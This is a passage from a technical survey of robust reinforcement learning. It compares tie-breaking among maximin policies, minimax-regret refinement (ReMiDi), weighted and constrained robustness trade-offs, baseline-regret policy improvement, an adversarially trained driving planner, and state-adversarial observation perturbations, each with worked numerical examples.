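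The proof for step 5 has a gap. It claims that a quadratic function can be zero along a line segment only if its quadratic terms cancel. This is true for one variable but not for several, since x² is zero everywhere on the line x = 0 and positive elsewhere. The theorem may still be true, and the tests that leave a single policy have separate proofs.

Abate and colleagues tried the method on grids where the agent has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible but sometimes slips and stays where it is. Each direction has two actions, one with a fixed slipping probability and one whose slipping probability may be lower but is never higher. The two tie in the worst case, but only the uncertain action is best-effort.

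PRISM, a widely used program for analysing Markov decision processes, tended to keep whichever action came first in the model file. In grids with 100 to 10,000 states, it chose the best-effort action in 85% to 90% of states when that action came first and in 21% to 23% when it came second. Adding step 2 raised these shares to 100% in every case. The extra step nearly doubled the running time on the smallest grid, from 2.0 to 3.9 seconds, but added only about 11% on the largest.

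In a separate program for s-rectangular sets, tested on a grid of 900 states, step 2 raised the running time from 164 to 274 seconds, while the derivative test in step 4 raised it only to 172 seconds. In theory, though, the derivative test can require on the order of S⁴A operations for S states and A actions, so it could be slow in large models.

These experiments measured running times and the share of states with the right action, but not returns. The gain on a target depends on how much better the target is than the worst case. If the worst slipping probability is 25% and the true one is 15%, the agent needs about 1.18 attempts per move instead of 1.33. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) does measure gains, and reports significantly better results outside the worst case on a facility location problem.

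### A best-effort policy can still be the wrong choice

A best-effort policy need not be the best of the tied policies on a particular target. Suppose three policies for a drone have these returns:

| Policy | Storm | Breeze | Calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 4 |

All three policies tie in the worst case. A dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other. Step 2 selects B because of its return in calm air. If the target is a breeze, B's return is 2 lower than A's, and even C has a higher return than B.

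A designer who knows the nominal model should use it in step 2 instead of the most favourable model. This selects the tied policy that performs best on the target. Another theorem from Abate and colleagues implies that this policy is best-effort if no other maximin policy performs as well there.

A common shortcut keeps only the actions with the highest worst-case return from each state, which can remove useful policies. Suppose the drone sometimes has to take a detour, where a safe action always returns 5, while a risky action returns 10 on the target but 1 in the worst case. The shortcut would discard the risky action. But a trip without a detour returns 0, so the worst case from the start never includes a detour. The risky action therefore leaves the worst-case return from the start at 0, and on each detour in the target it returns 5 more than the safe action.

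Tie-breaking also does nothing when the maximin policy is unique, and a tiny change can make it unique. If a₁ in the two-state example earned an extra 0.001 each time, always choosing it would have a worst-case return of 0.01, and every other policy would have less. The maximin criterion would then select a₁, gaining 0.01 in the worst case and losing about 1.59 on the target. Abate and colleagues leave such near-ties to future work. (Handling them means accepting a slightly lower worst-case return, which "Setting the permitted loss before training for robustness" discusses.)

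### How minimax regret stops improving the agent

With minimax regret, a tie can also deprive the agent of practice. Beukman and colleagues describe a T-maze in which the agent has to turn left or right without seeing the goal. It earns 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one. Tossing a coin averages 0, while a specialist earns 1, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 1. The other levels are ordinary mazes, where the agent earns at most 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing, so regret there can't exceed 0.9.

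An agent that tosses a coin in the T-mazes and fails in every ordinary maze is therefore a minimax-regret policy. In equilibrium, the adversary in the training game chooses the two T-mazes equally often and never builds an ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. It requires some levels with high regret that no policy can remove, and other levels that the agent can tell apart from these and could still improve on.

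Suppose 99% of the target levels are ordinary mazes and the rest are T-mazes with the goal equally often on each side. Minimax-regret policies can then have target losses anywhere from 0 to about 0.89. All of these losses are below the limit R⋆ − I from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, which is 0.99 here, so the limit doesn't distinguish policies that solve mazes from those that don't.

SAMPLR, which restores the target odds of hidden features, doesn't remove this problem. Beukman and colleagues point out that it assumes the training levels and the target share support, but here the adversary has dropped the ordinary mazes entirely.

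### Refining the regret game

Beukman and colleagues propose to solve a series of regret games:

1. Solve the usual game, which yields a minimax-regret policy and a set of levels that the adversary uses.
2. Freeze the policy's behaviour in every history it can meet on those levels.
3. Start a new game in which the adversary can use only the remaining levels and the agent can change its behaviour only in the remaining histories. Solve it for the lowest worst-case regret.
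4. Freeze the new behaviour as well, and repeat until an adversary has used every level.

In the maze example, the agent learns in the first game to choose left or right at random in the T-mazes. The second game removes those levels, so the adversary has to use ordinary mazes and the agent learns to solve them.

The final policy is called Bayesian level-perfect. Beukman and colleagues prove that it is still a minimax-regret policy, and that each new game leaves regret unchanged on the levels from earlier games and cannot raise the largest regret on the remaining levels. This is because the agent could always keep its previous policy, so an equilibrium of the new game is at least as good.

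Minimising worst-case regret afresh after every history can destroy the original guarantee. In an example from Beukman and colleagues, an agent bets $100 on whether it is on level A or level B, after seeing a signal that is correct 99% of the time. Following the signal earns $98 on average on either level, for a regret of $2. If the agent instead minimises worst-case regret again after seeing the signal, treating both levels as possible and ignoring their probabilities, it tosses a coin, and its regret rises to $100 on both levels. Freezing avoids this because later games never change behaviour that an earlier guarantee depends on.

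However, freezing restricts later games. If a remaining level begins with the same observations as a level from an earlier game, the agent must take the same first actions, even if others would be better. The refined policy therefore doesn't always have the lowest possible regret on the remaining levels.

The refinement doesn't use the target probabilities either. Beukman and colleagues prove that in each history the policy can reach, it acts optimally for some beliefs about the levels, but those beliefs come from the adversaries' choices. In the two-fruit task, the first game already uses both levels, so refinement changes nothing and the target loss stays at 0.21.

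### Experiments with unavoidable regret

Beukman and colleagues' ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) applies this idea to neural networks. It runs robust prioritised level replay with several stores of levels, one after another. It keeps a level out of a new store if the agent's run on that level looks exactly like a run on a level in an earlier store. ReMiDi trains a single network throughout, updating it only on the parts of runs that look different from earlier levels. This protects the earlier behaviour only approximately, because the same network weights also affect the new behaviour.

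The baselines were two versions of level replay, one using exact regret and one selecting levels by low return. The effect is clearest in a small task with six levels and two actions. When each level had its own observation, ordinary regret training reached zero regret on every level. When pairs of levels shared an observation, ordinary regret training reached the best result only on the pair with the largest unavoidable regret, 1. ReMiDi reached the lowest possible worst-case regret on every pair.

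On one of the other pairs, action A earns −0.1 on one level and 0.7 on the other, while action B earns 0.1 and −0.7. The agent minimizes its worst-case regret, at 0.175, by choosing A 87.5% of the time. If the two levels are equally likely on the target, always choosing A earns 0.3 and the refined policy earns 0.225. The refined policy's target loss is therefore still 0.075, although ordinary minimax regret would permit a much larger loss.

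Another test used 64 levers, only one of which was correct. On some levels the agent could see which one, and it received 1 for choosing correctly and −1 otherwise. On the others it had to guess, and the rewards were 10 and −10. A random guess has a regret of about 19.7 on those levels, while no policy can have a regret above 2 when the answer is visible. Level replay therefore trained almost entirely on guessing. ReMiDi and level replay both found the correct lever about 1.5% of the time when it was hidden. When it was visible, ReMiDi always chose it, while level replay was effectively still guessing.

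In the mixture of T-mazes and ordinary mazes, level replay trained almost only on T-mazes and did worse than ReMiDi on unseen ordinary mazes. ReMiDi also did better when the adversary could blindfold the agent, although level replay still solved many of the test mazes.

The robot experiments come closest to measuring performance under ordinary conditions. Some levels required a simulated robot to walk while a disturbance scaled its actions. Others required it to guess an arbitrary action for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The team then tested walking without any disturbance. The figures are mean returns and standard deviations over ten training runs:

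| Robot | Level replay with regret | Selection by low return | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 ± 2 | −49 ± 4 | 257 ± 35 |
| Half-Cheetah | −19 ± 14 | −16 ± 3 | 321 ± 16 |
| Hopper | 67 ± 19 | 86 ± 15 | 193 ± 2 |
| Walker | 126 ± 68 | 148 ± 67 | 344 ± 21 |

These differences are large, but Beukman and colleagues built the tasks to produce unavoidable regret, and a reward of 10,000 for a guess is extreme. The table also doesn't include an agent trained only to walk without disturbances, so ReMiDi's target loss can't be calculated from it. Beukman and colleagues note that stagnation was not a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One policy could often do well on every level, and inexact estimates of regret kept the adversary from settling on levels where regret was unavoidable. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common.

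ReMiDi also requires checking whether a run could have come from an earlier level. This check was exact in the experiments because the environments were deterministic. With random transitions, it would require either a learned model of which histories are likely or treating the random seed as part of the level.

### Replacing regret with learnability

Later work has mostly looked for a better way to score levels instead of refining the game. *No Regrets* (2024) cites the stagnation result and selects levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. It scores levels by learnability, which Monette and colleagues describe as a prevailing alternative to regret. A level that the agent solves with probability p has a learnability of p(1 − p). This is 0 if the agent always solves or always fails the level, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5.

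This would help in the lever game, where a random guess succeeds with probability 1/64 and the score is only about 0.015, but not in the T-mazes. An agent that guesses there succeeds half the time, so those levels get the highest possible score even though the agent has nothing more to learn. An ordinary maze that it solves 90% of the time scores 0.09. *No Regrets* reports more effective training on its own tasks, but an agent that is still learning and one that has to guess get the same score if they succeed equally often.

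Minimax regret is also still used as a training goal. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) repeats Dennis and colleagues' guarantee about solving every solvable level. That guarantee doesn't cover the T-mazes, because no single policy always succeeds in both.

A designer who has a particular target in mind can use samples from it to choose levels. Beukman and colleagues cite Garcin and colleagues (2024), who use a small sample from the target to steer level generation. Such a sample provides a reason to keep ordinary mazes in training even when they have lower regret than the T-mazes.

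## Setting the permitted loss before training for robustness

Abate and colleagues choose among policies that tie exactly in the worst case, so they can improve target return without lowering worst-case return. When policies only nearly tie, the designer has to accept a slightly lower worst-case return to get that improvement, and so has to decide how much target return to give up for a given amount of protection. Some methods express this decision as a weight, while others limit the loss relative to either the optimum or a policy already in use.

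### Weighting target return against worst-case return

Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, take a single nominal model as the target and maximise

λJ(π) + (1 − λ)W(π).

In the weighted sum λJ(π) + (1 − λ)W(π), J(π) is the return on the nominal model, W(π) is the worst-case return, and λ lies between 0 and 1. Maximising the sum gives a maximin policy when λ is 0 and a non-robust optimum when λ is 1. Xu and Mannor state that every policy on the trade-off curve maximises this sum for some λ. Conversely, any policy that maximises it for a λ strictly between 0 and 1 lies on the curve.

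The two-fruit task fits their setting, because only the rewards are uncertain. An agent that eats the apple with probability x earns 3 − 0.9x on the target and, for x up to 10/13, 3x in the worst case. The weighted sum is

λ(3 − 0.9x) + (1 − λ)3x = 3λ + (3 − 3.9λ)x.

If λ is above 10/13, or about 0.77, the sum falls as x rises, so the agent always eats the banana. If λ is below 10/13, the best choice is the maximin policy. At exactly 10/13, these two policies tie with every policy between them. Moving λ from 0.76 to 0.78 therefore changes the target loss from 0.69 to 0, and a designer who would accept a loss of 0.25 can't reach it by adjusting the weight. This happens because the trade-off curve is a straight line here, so each 0.1 of target return given up always raises worst-case return by about 0.33.

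The weight does put a limit on the loss. Let π_λ be the policy that maximises the sum and π_N the non-robust optimum. Since π_λ has at least as high a sum as π_N,

J⋆ − J(π_λ) ≤ [(1 − λ)/λ] × [W(π_λ) − W(π_N)].

For the fruit agent with λ just below 10/13, the right-hand side is 0.3 × 2.31 = 0.69, which equals the actual loss. A designer who wants to guarantee a loss of at most 0.25 before solving the weighted problem for any λ can replace W(π_λ) with the best worst-case return, 2.31. The inequality then requires λ to be at least 0.90. At that weight the agent always eats the banana, so its loss is zero and it gets no protection against the worst case.

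### Why one linear program gives the whole curve

Picking a single λ in advance is hard, so Xu and Mannor compute the best policies for every λ at once. Their method works when only the rewards are uncertain and Nature chooses them separately for each state, from a set with flat faces such as a range of costs. (The rewards of different actions in the same state can be linked, as they are for the two fruits.)

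The method describes a policy by n(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The visits to a state must equal the runs that start there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. These constraints are linear in n, and so is the nominal return, which is the sum of r(s, a) × n(s, a).

The worst-case return is the lowest value of the same sum over the possible rewards. For a fixed n, Nature is solving a linear program. Duality turns Nature's minimum into a maximum over some additional variables, which the designer can choose together with n. The result is

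maximise λ × (one linear expression) + (1 − λ) × (another linear expression),

subject to constraints that don't contain λ.

Changing λ changes the direction of improvement but not the region of possible solutions. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of this region. A corner stays optimal for a range of λ, and then a neighbouring corner becomes optimal. The algorithm solves the problem at λ = 0, finds the next λ at which a neighbouring corner becomes better, moves to that corner, and repeats until λ = 1. For the fruit agent, the optimal corner changes once, at λ = 10/13. In theory, the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, although Xu and Mannor note that the algorithm works well in practice.

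They give versions for discounted returns, for long-run averages under the unichain assumption, and for runs of fixed length. For runs of fixed length, the program works backwards from the last step. The best weighted return from each state is a piecewise linear function of λ, so the program stores a few line segments for each state instead of one number.

When rewards are uncertain, applying the weight is also equivalent to using a smaller uncertainty set. Suppose the nominal cost of an action is 2 and the true cost lies between 1 and 3. Weighting the nominal and worst-case returns equally gives the same policy as a maximin calculation with costs from 1.5 to 2.5. In general, the set shrinks towards the nominal model by a factor of 1 − λ.

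### A curve for machine maintenance

Xu and Mannor apply the method to a machine that wears out in stages. At each step, the operator either replaces it at a known cost or keeps running it and risks another stage of wear. The running cost is uncertain, and its range widens as the machine wears. The operator has to replace a machine that reaches the last stage.

The policy that ignores uncertainty has a nominal cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The maximin policy, at the other end of the curve, has a nominal cost of 18.76 and a worst-case cost of 25.68. Full robustness raises the nominal cost by 1.97 and lowers the worst-case cost by 3.60, both about 12%. The general bound from the worst-case return allows a target loss of up to 25.68 − 16.79 = 8.89, more than four times the actual loss.

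An operator can also stop partway along the curve. If they pick one of the two end policies at random before the first step, the nominal cost is the weighted average of the two policies' nominal costs, and the worst-case cost is no higher than the weighted average of their worst-case costs. The curve therefore never lies above the straight line between its ends. A permitted loss of 0.5 is about a quarter of the full 1.97, so it lowers the worst-case cost by at least about a quarter of the full 3.60, or about 0.91.

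Xu and Mannor evaluated each policy on 300 random sets of running costs, drawn uniformly from their ranges. The draws average out to the nominal costs, so policies with λ near 1 had the lowest mean cost, but they did worse on measures that weight high costs more heavily. An operator who has the right target model may therefore still choose a robust policy to avoid expensive outcomes, even though it doesn't lower the average cost.

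### Uncertain transitions make the past matter

When the transition probabilities are uncertain, the best choice in a state can depend on how the agent got there. Xu and Mannor show this with an example in which a run goes left or right with equal probability:

- On the left, the nominal model always ends the run with a reward of 10. The worst model leads to a junction instead.
- On the right, both models lead to the junction.
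- At the junction, the safe action earns 5. The risky action earns 8 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst model.

With λ = 0.5, the agent should play safe if it came from the left and take the risk if it came from the right:

| Choice at the junction | Nominal return | Worst-case return | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 7.5 | 5.0 | 6.25 |
| Always risky | 9.0 | 4.0 | 6.50 |
| Safe from the left, risky from the right | 9.0 | 4.5 | 6.75 |

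The weighted sum is the average return of an agent that believes it has a 0.5 probability of being in the nominal model and a 0.5 probability of being in the worst one, with the model fixed for the whole run. Arriving at the junction from the left is impossible in the nominal model, so the agent can conclude that it is in the worst model, where the risky action earns only 4. Arriving from the right gives no evidence, and the risky action then averages 6. The model acts as a hidden parameter, and the agent's history is evidence about it. If only the rewards are uncertain, the states the agent visits give no such evidence, because the transitions are the same in every model.

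Xu and Mannor conclude that the weighted problem may be intractable in general, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. Their example shows that memory can be necessary, but they don't prove the problem is computationally hard.

### Maximising robustness within a fixed loss

The weight λ has no natural unit, while a permitted loss does. A designer can therefore pose the problem directly:

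maximise W(π) among the policies with J(π) ≥ J⋆ − ε.

For the fruit agent with ε = 0.25, the limit on x is 0.25/0.9, or about 0.28, and the guaranteed return is three times that, or about 0.83. The constraint reaches a point on the straight part of the curve that the weighted sum skips. When only rewards are uncertain, the calculation needs two linear programs. The first finds J⋆, and the second maximises the worst-case return with one additional linear constraint on the nominal return.

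Even at ε = 0, it can be possible to improve robustness. In the junction example, two policies in the table earn the optimal nominal return of 9.0, and the one that uses memory has a worst-case return 0.5 higher. It loses no return on the target because the agent never reaches the junction from the left under the nominal model. Setting the permitted loss first gives priority to target return, whereas tie-breaking among maximin policies gives priority to worst-case return. Any ε above zero widens the set of policies the designer can choose from.

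### Training with ranked objectives

For a large neural network, nobody knows J⋆ before training, so the program has to estimate it during training. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) provides algorithms for objectives in a strict order of importance, where the second objective is used only to choose among policies that are best on the first. The paper proves that these algorithms converge to policies that are optimal under this ordering, and uses them to impose safety constraints on an agent.

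*Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022) adapts this approach to robustness. Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues published a later version as *Bounded robustness in reinforcement learning via lexicographic objectives* (2024). The method's first objective is the return with accurate observations, and its second is robustness to noise in the observations. A strict order would admit only policies that are exactly optimal on the target, so the method allows a tolerance, or slack, of ε and looks for the most robust policy whose target loss is at most ε.

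The training program enforces the limit with a multiplier μ, which sets how much return counts relative to robustness:

1. The program estimates the highest return that the learner can reach when it pursues return alone.
2. It changes the policy in the direction that raises robustness plus μ times return.
3. If the return is more than ε below the estimate, the program raises μ. If the return is comfortably inside the limit, it lowers μ towards zero.

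Suppose that the estimated optimum is 100 and ε is 5. A policy that earns 92 is 3 below the limit of 95, so μ rises and the next updates favour return. Once the policy earns 97, μ falls and the updates favour robustness. The multiplier μ plays the same role as λ/(1 − λ) in the weighted sum, but the designer only has to choose ε.

The resulting guarantee is that the final policy loses at most ε compared with the optimum of the first objective. Jarne Ornia and colleagues can add their scheme to any policy-gradient algorithm, meaning one that improves a policy by small steps in the direction of higher return, and the combination keeps that algorithm's convergence properties. In tests on safety-critical tasks, the scheme helped policies withstand errors in their observations. (The section "Perturbed observations" covers such errors, along with methods that limit the drop in return under an attack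 on the sensors.)

The guarantee limits loss relative to the best policy the learner finds, which may be far from optimal. On the fruit task, the ordinary learner levelled off near 1.0, although 3.0 was possible. Using that result as the optimum, a ranked method with ε = 0.1 would accept a policy that earns 0.9. The constraint would appear to hold, but the target loss would be 2.1.

The order of the objectives also matters when comparing results. *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* proves limits on how far a learner with ranked objectives can fall behind the best strategy, but its motivating example ranks safety above performance. In that order, even a small gain in safety justifies any loss of performance, as under the maximin criterion.

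### Guarantees relative to an existing policy

A company that already has a working policy may care less about the distance to an unknown optimum than about whether a new policy could be worse. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, start from an existing policy π_B and a model estimated from data. The uncertainty set contains every model within a known error of the estimate. They look for the policy that maximises

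the minimum over models θ in the set of V(π; θ) − V(π_B; θ).

The existing policy π_B scores zero on this criterion, so the best policy scores at least zero. The best policy therefore earns at least as much as π_B in every model in the set. If the set contains the true target model, the best policy's loss on the target is no greater than π_B's, so it is ε-optimal there if π_B is.

A maximin policy gives no such assurance. Consider three policies and two models:

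| Policy | Return in the target model | Return in the bad model |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Cautious | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Improved | 10.5 | 1.5 |

The maximin criterion selects the cautious policy, which earns 1 more than the existing policy in the bad model but 7 less on the target. The improved policy earns 0.5 more than the existing policy both in the bad model and on the target, so the criterion from Petrik and colleagues selects it.

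A common safeguard is to accept a new policy only if its worst-case return is above the best-case return of the existing one. Petrik and colleagues show how strict that test is with a two-step decision. In the first step, the existing policy earns 0 and an alternative earns 1. In the second, both take the same action, which earns either +10 or −10. The alternative therefore earns 11 or −9 in total, and the existing policy earns 10 or −10, so the alternative is better by 1 in both cases. It still fails the test because −9 is below +10. This comparison combines a bad result for one policy with a good result for the other, although both would face the same world. Even the existing policy would fail against itself, since −10 is below +10. The maximin calculation does find the better policy here, and only the acceptance test rules it out.

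The best policy under this criterion may have to randomise. In another example from Petrik and colleagues, one new action improves on the existing policy by 1 in the first model and by 0 in the second, and another new action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them by a fair coin toss guarantees an average improvement of 0.5 in both models.

### What the loss bound and the computation require

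Petrik and colleagues also bound the loss in terms of the model error. With rewards between −R and R, the target loss is at most the smaller of the existing policy's loss and

[2γR/(1 − γ)²] × (average error along the optimal policy + average error along the existing policy).

The error at a state and action is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities. Each average of this error is taken over the states that the corresponding policy visits. If γ = 0.9, R = 1 and both averages are 0.001, the bound is 180 × 0.002 = 0.36, on a scale where returns run from −10 to 10. A policy that simply maximises return in the estimated model has a weaker bound, which uses the largest error anywhere, including in states that no good policy visits.

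Reaching an average error of 0.001 requires a lot of data. For ten states and two actions, Petrik and colleagues' formula for 95% confidence gives an error of about 0.016 even after 100,000 observations of each state-action pair, which makes the bound about 5.8. In many problems, therefore, the useful part of the guarantee is the comparison with the existing policy.

The comparison is also hard to compute. Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, even for sets that are rectangular for each state and action, and so is just finding the worst model for a given pair of policies. The worst model makes the new policy's return as low as possible relative to the old one's, and changing the transitions at one state can affect both returns. The effect on the gap between them depends on how often each policy reaches that state, which depends on the transitions at other states, so the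 worst model can't be found one state at a time.

If the designer knows exactly what happens under the existing policy π_B, that policy's return is a constant. Subtracting a constant doesn't change how policies rank, so the problem becomes an ordinary maximin problem, solvable in polynomial time. Petrik and colleagues base an approximate method on this. It assumes no error for the actions π_B takes and keeps the full error for all others, so the solution departs from π_B only where the data support the change. The assumption is often reasonable because the data usually come from running π_B. But if the estimates for those actions are wrong, the true model may lie outside the reduced set of models, and the guarantee of no loss no longer holds.

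In experiments, the approximate method did best where it had little data. One task modelled customers moving through a website, with an existing policy that ignored how satisfied they were. With few samples, the method improved on that policy by much more than the standard test did. Maximising return in the estimated model could be much worse than keeping the existing policy. The other task was trading electricity with a battery, with an existing policy that grouped ten price levels into three. The method had the best results in most cases, but these were averages over only five runs, compared with 40 for the website task.

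### A driving planner with a performance floor

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, apply a floor of this kind to a self-driving planner, the program that chooses a car's path. They start from an existing planner called Plan-R1 and keep a frozen copy of it as the reference. Their training has two stages:

1. A neural network that predicts how other road users move learns to turn one or two of them into attackers, which block the car or cut in front of it. The planner doesn't change during this stage.
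2. The attackers stop learning, and the planner trains both against them and in normal simulated traffic.

The program compares the planner with the reference when both are under attack in the same scene, so a situation that neither can handle doesn't dominate training. It also gives more weight to whichever attack the planner handles worse. For example, if an attack by two vehicles is the worse one and has a probability of 10%, its weight rises to 40%.

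In normal traffic, let m be the planner's return minus the reference's return in the same scene. The penalty is zero as long as m is at least −ε, and it is the square of the excess when the planner falls further behind. A second penalty discourages large changes in the planner's action probabilities. Nie and colleagues prove that

average normal return ≥ reference's average normal return − ε − √(average penalty).

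With ε = 0.01 and an average penalty of 0.0004, the planner is at most 0.03 below the reference. The inequality follows from the definition of the penalty, so it holds for any planner, however badly trained. Training may not make the penalty small, so the designer has to measure it afterwards.

Nie and colleagues tested the planner on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving, and on InterPlan, which adds difficult events to nuPlan scenes. Scores are out of 100. In reactive tests, the other vehicles respond to the planner's car.

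| Test | Plan-R1 | After robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenes, non-reactive | 91.23 | 91.24 |
| Random scenes, reactive | 90.04 | 90.71 |
| Hard scenes, non-reactive | 77.45 | 80.05 |
| Hard scenes, reactive | 77.20 | 78.48 |
| InterPlan | 56.64 | 58.74 |
| InterPlan-LongTail | 34.89 | 40.70 |

The random scenes come closest to a target distribution of ordinary traffic, and the planner did no worse on them. On the hard non-reactive scenes, the standard deviation between training runs was 0.40, so the gain of 2.60 is probably real. The gain of 0.67 on random scenes is less certain. The largest gain was on InterPlan-LongTail, a set of 80 scenes that Nie and colleagues built themselves, with pedestrians stepping into the road.

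Staying above the floor doesn't make the robust planner near-optimal. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored 91.64 on the random reactive scenes. The robust planner improved on its reference, but its target loss on that test is therefore still at least 0.93 points.

Nie and colleagues also varied the protection of normal driving, which gives the clearest evidence of what the floor costs and saves:

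| Protection of normal driving | Random scenes, reactive | Hard scenes, non-reactive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.60 | 80.20 |
| Half the usual weight on progress | 89.85 | 79.75 |
| Usual weight | 90.71 | 80.05 |
| Double the usual weight | 90.82 | 78.90 |

Without protection, the planner scored 1.44 below Plan-R1 on random scenes. The usual protection raised the score there by 2.11 and lowered it by only 0.15 on hard scenes. Doubling the penalty weight added another 0.11 on random scenes but lowered the score on hard ones by 1.15. With half the weight, the planner fell slightly below Plan-R1. So the permitted loss in this method depends on the penalty weight as well as on ε, and the designer finds it by testing.

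### What each method has to know

The methods differ in what they measure the loss against, and so in what goes wrong when the designer misjudges the target.

| Method | What the designer supplies | Effect of a wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Nominal model, uncertainty set, λ (or a choice from the curve) | The whole curve shows the wrong target returns |
| Constrained form | Nominal model, uncertainty set, ε | The loss can exceed ε |
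| Ranked training | Target environment for training, noise model, ε | The loss can exceed ε, also if the learner misses the optimum |
| Baseline regret | Existing policy, estimated model, error limits | No effect on the promise if the true model is in the set |
| Driving planner | Reference planner, model of normal traffic, ε and penalty weights | The measured floor may not hold in real traffic |

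Suppose the fruit agent's designer believes that the apple is correct 70% of the time and sets ε = 0.25. The resulting policy has x of about 0.28. If the apple is actually correct 90% of the time, this policy earns about 1.47 out of a possible 2.70. The loss of 1.23 is almost five times the permitted amount, while the maximin policy would have lost only 0.39. The earlier limit for wrong odds in training now limits how far the loss can exceed ε. With 20% of the probability misplaced and ranges of 6.4 for the chosen policy and 3 for the true optimum, that limit is 0.2 × (6.4 + 3), or about 1.9.

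Now suppose the agent already chooses between the fruits by tossing a fair coin. Minimising baseline regret leaves this policy unchanged, because eating either fruit more often lowers the return on one of the two levels. The agent loses 0.45 if the apple is correct 70% of the time and 0.85 if it is correct 90% of the time. The agent is still guaranteed to do no worse than the coin on both targets, but it doesn't benefit even if the designer knows the odds.

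Keeping the driving planner close to the reference planner offers some protection when the traffic model is wrong. Nie and colleagues prove a limit that holds for any fixed traffic behaviour if the two planners' action probabilities differ by at most δ in total variation distance in every situation. The chance that the planners have chosen differently by step t is then at most tδ. Over 20 steps with rewards between −1 and 1 and no discounting, their returns differ by at most 420δ, which is 4.2 for δ = 0.01. However, the training penalty limits only the average difference along simulated normal drives, so the planners may differ by more than δ in situations the simulator never produced.

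## Perturbed observations

Nie and colleagues trained their driving planner against other vehicles that behaved badly. A policy can also fail in the traffic it trained for if its sensor readings are inaccurate. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates and hits a wall because the coordinates are slightly off. Readings are accurate on the target distribution, so the target loss is the return that a policy gives up there in exchange for protection against inaccurate readings.

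### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues add an opponent to the Markov decision process. Each step goes as follows:

1. The world is in a true state s.
2. The opponent shows the agent a state ν(s), which it picks from a set B(s) of permitted readings.
3. The agent chooses its action as if ν(s) were the true state.
4. The reward and the next state follow from the action and the true state s, exactly as before.

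B(s) usually contains the states within a fixed distance of s, such as every altitude within two metres of the true one. Zhang and colleagues assume that the opponent chooses based only on the current true state, using a fixed rule.

The opponent picks whichever reading most harms the policy. With random sensor noise, by contrast, each wrong reading has a fixed probability and the agent can plan for the average. For a fixed policy in a small model, repeated updates can find the worst-case return W(π), much as they do for rectangular uncertainty sets.

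If the accurate reading is always among the permitted ones, no policy earns more in the worst case than on the target. The basic limit on a maximin policy's loss requires only this, so it still holds, and the target loss is at most the amount by which the non-robust optimum degrades under the worst readings. The limit σH₀ does not apply here because it relies on a small change in the transition probabilities, and a small error in a reading can make the agent take a completely different action.

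### Why no policy may be best from every state

In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy is optimal from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues show that this can fail once an opponent controls the readings. Their example has three states, two actions and γ = 0.99:

- In S₁, action A₂ earns 1 and leads to S₂. Action A₁ earns nothing and leaves the agent in S₁.
- In S₂, A₁ earns 1 and leads to S₃. A₂ earns nothing and leaves the agent in S₂.
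- In S₃, A₁ earns 1 and leads to S₂. A₂ earns nothing and leads to S₁.

The opponent may show any state at any time. Zhang and colleagues give the returns of the ordinary optimum and the fair coin, and the others follow by arithmetic:

| Policy | From S₁, accurate readings | From S₁, worst readings | From S₂, accurate readings | From S₂, worst readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
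| Fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always A₁ | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| A₁ 88% of the time | 61 | 61 | 65 | 65 |

The agent can earn 100 from S₂ under the worst readings only by choosing A₁ whatever it sees. But that policy earns nothing from S₁, where choosing by coin flip earns 50. So no policy is best from both states.

The target loss therefore depends on where runs start. If they start in S₂, always choosing A₁ is optimal under both accurate and worst-case readings, so the robust policy loses nothing on the target. If they start in S₁, the opponent can show the same state at every step, so any memoryless policy chooses A₁ with a fixed probability. The best fixed probability is about 88%, so the maximin policy earns 61 and loses 39 on the target. Without randomising, no memoryless policy earns more than 1 from S₁ in the worst case.

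Zhang and colleagues consider only policies without memory, but memory removes almost all of the conflict in their example. An agent that takes A₂ twice and then A₁ forever earns at least 98 from every state without using its readings. This works because the transitions are deterministic, so the agent knows where it is after two steps, wherever it began.

A designer can also avoid the problem by fixing the probabilities of the starting states, as the definition of J(π) already does. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, study teams of agents whose readings an opponent can perturb separately. They too find that there may be no policy that is best from every state, but they prove that, with finitely many states and actions, some policy always maximises the worst-case expected value. A policy that is optimal in this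 weaker sense can still have a large target loss.

### When the ordinary optimum is already robust

In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the strongest claim that robustness and ordinary performance don't conflict. They assume that for every state s, all states in B(s) have the same optimal actions as s, which they call the consistency assumption of policy. Under this assumption, an action that is optimal for the state the agent observes is also optimal for the true state, so the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy from every state and its target loss is zero.

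The result has a short proof:

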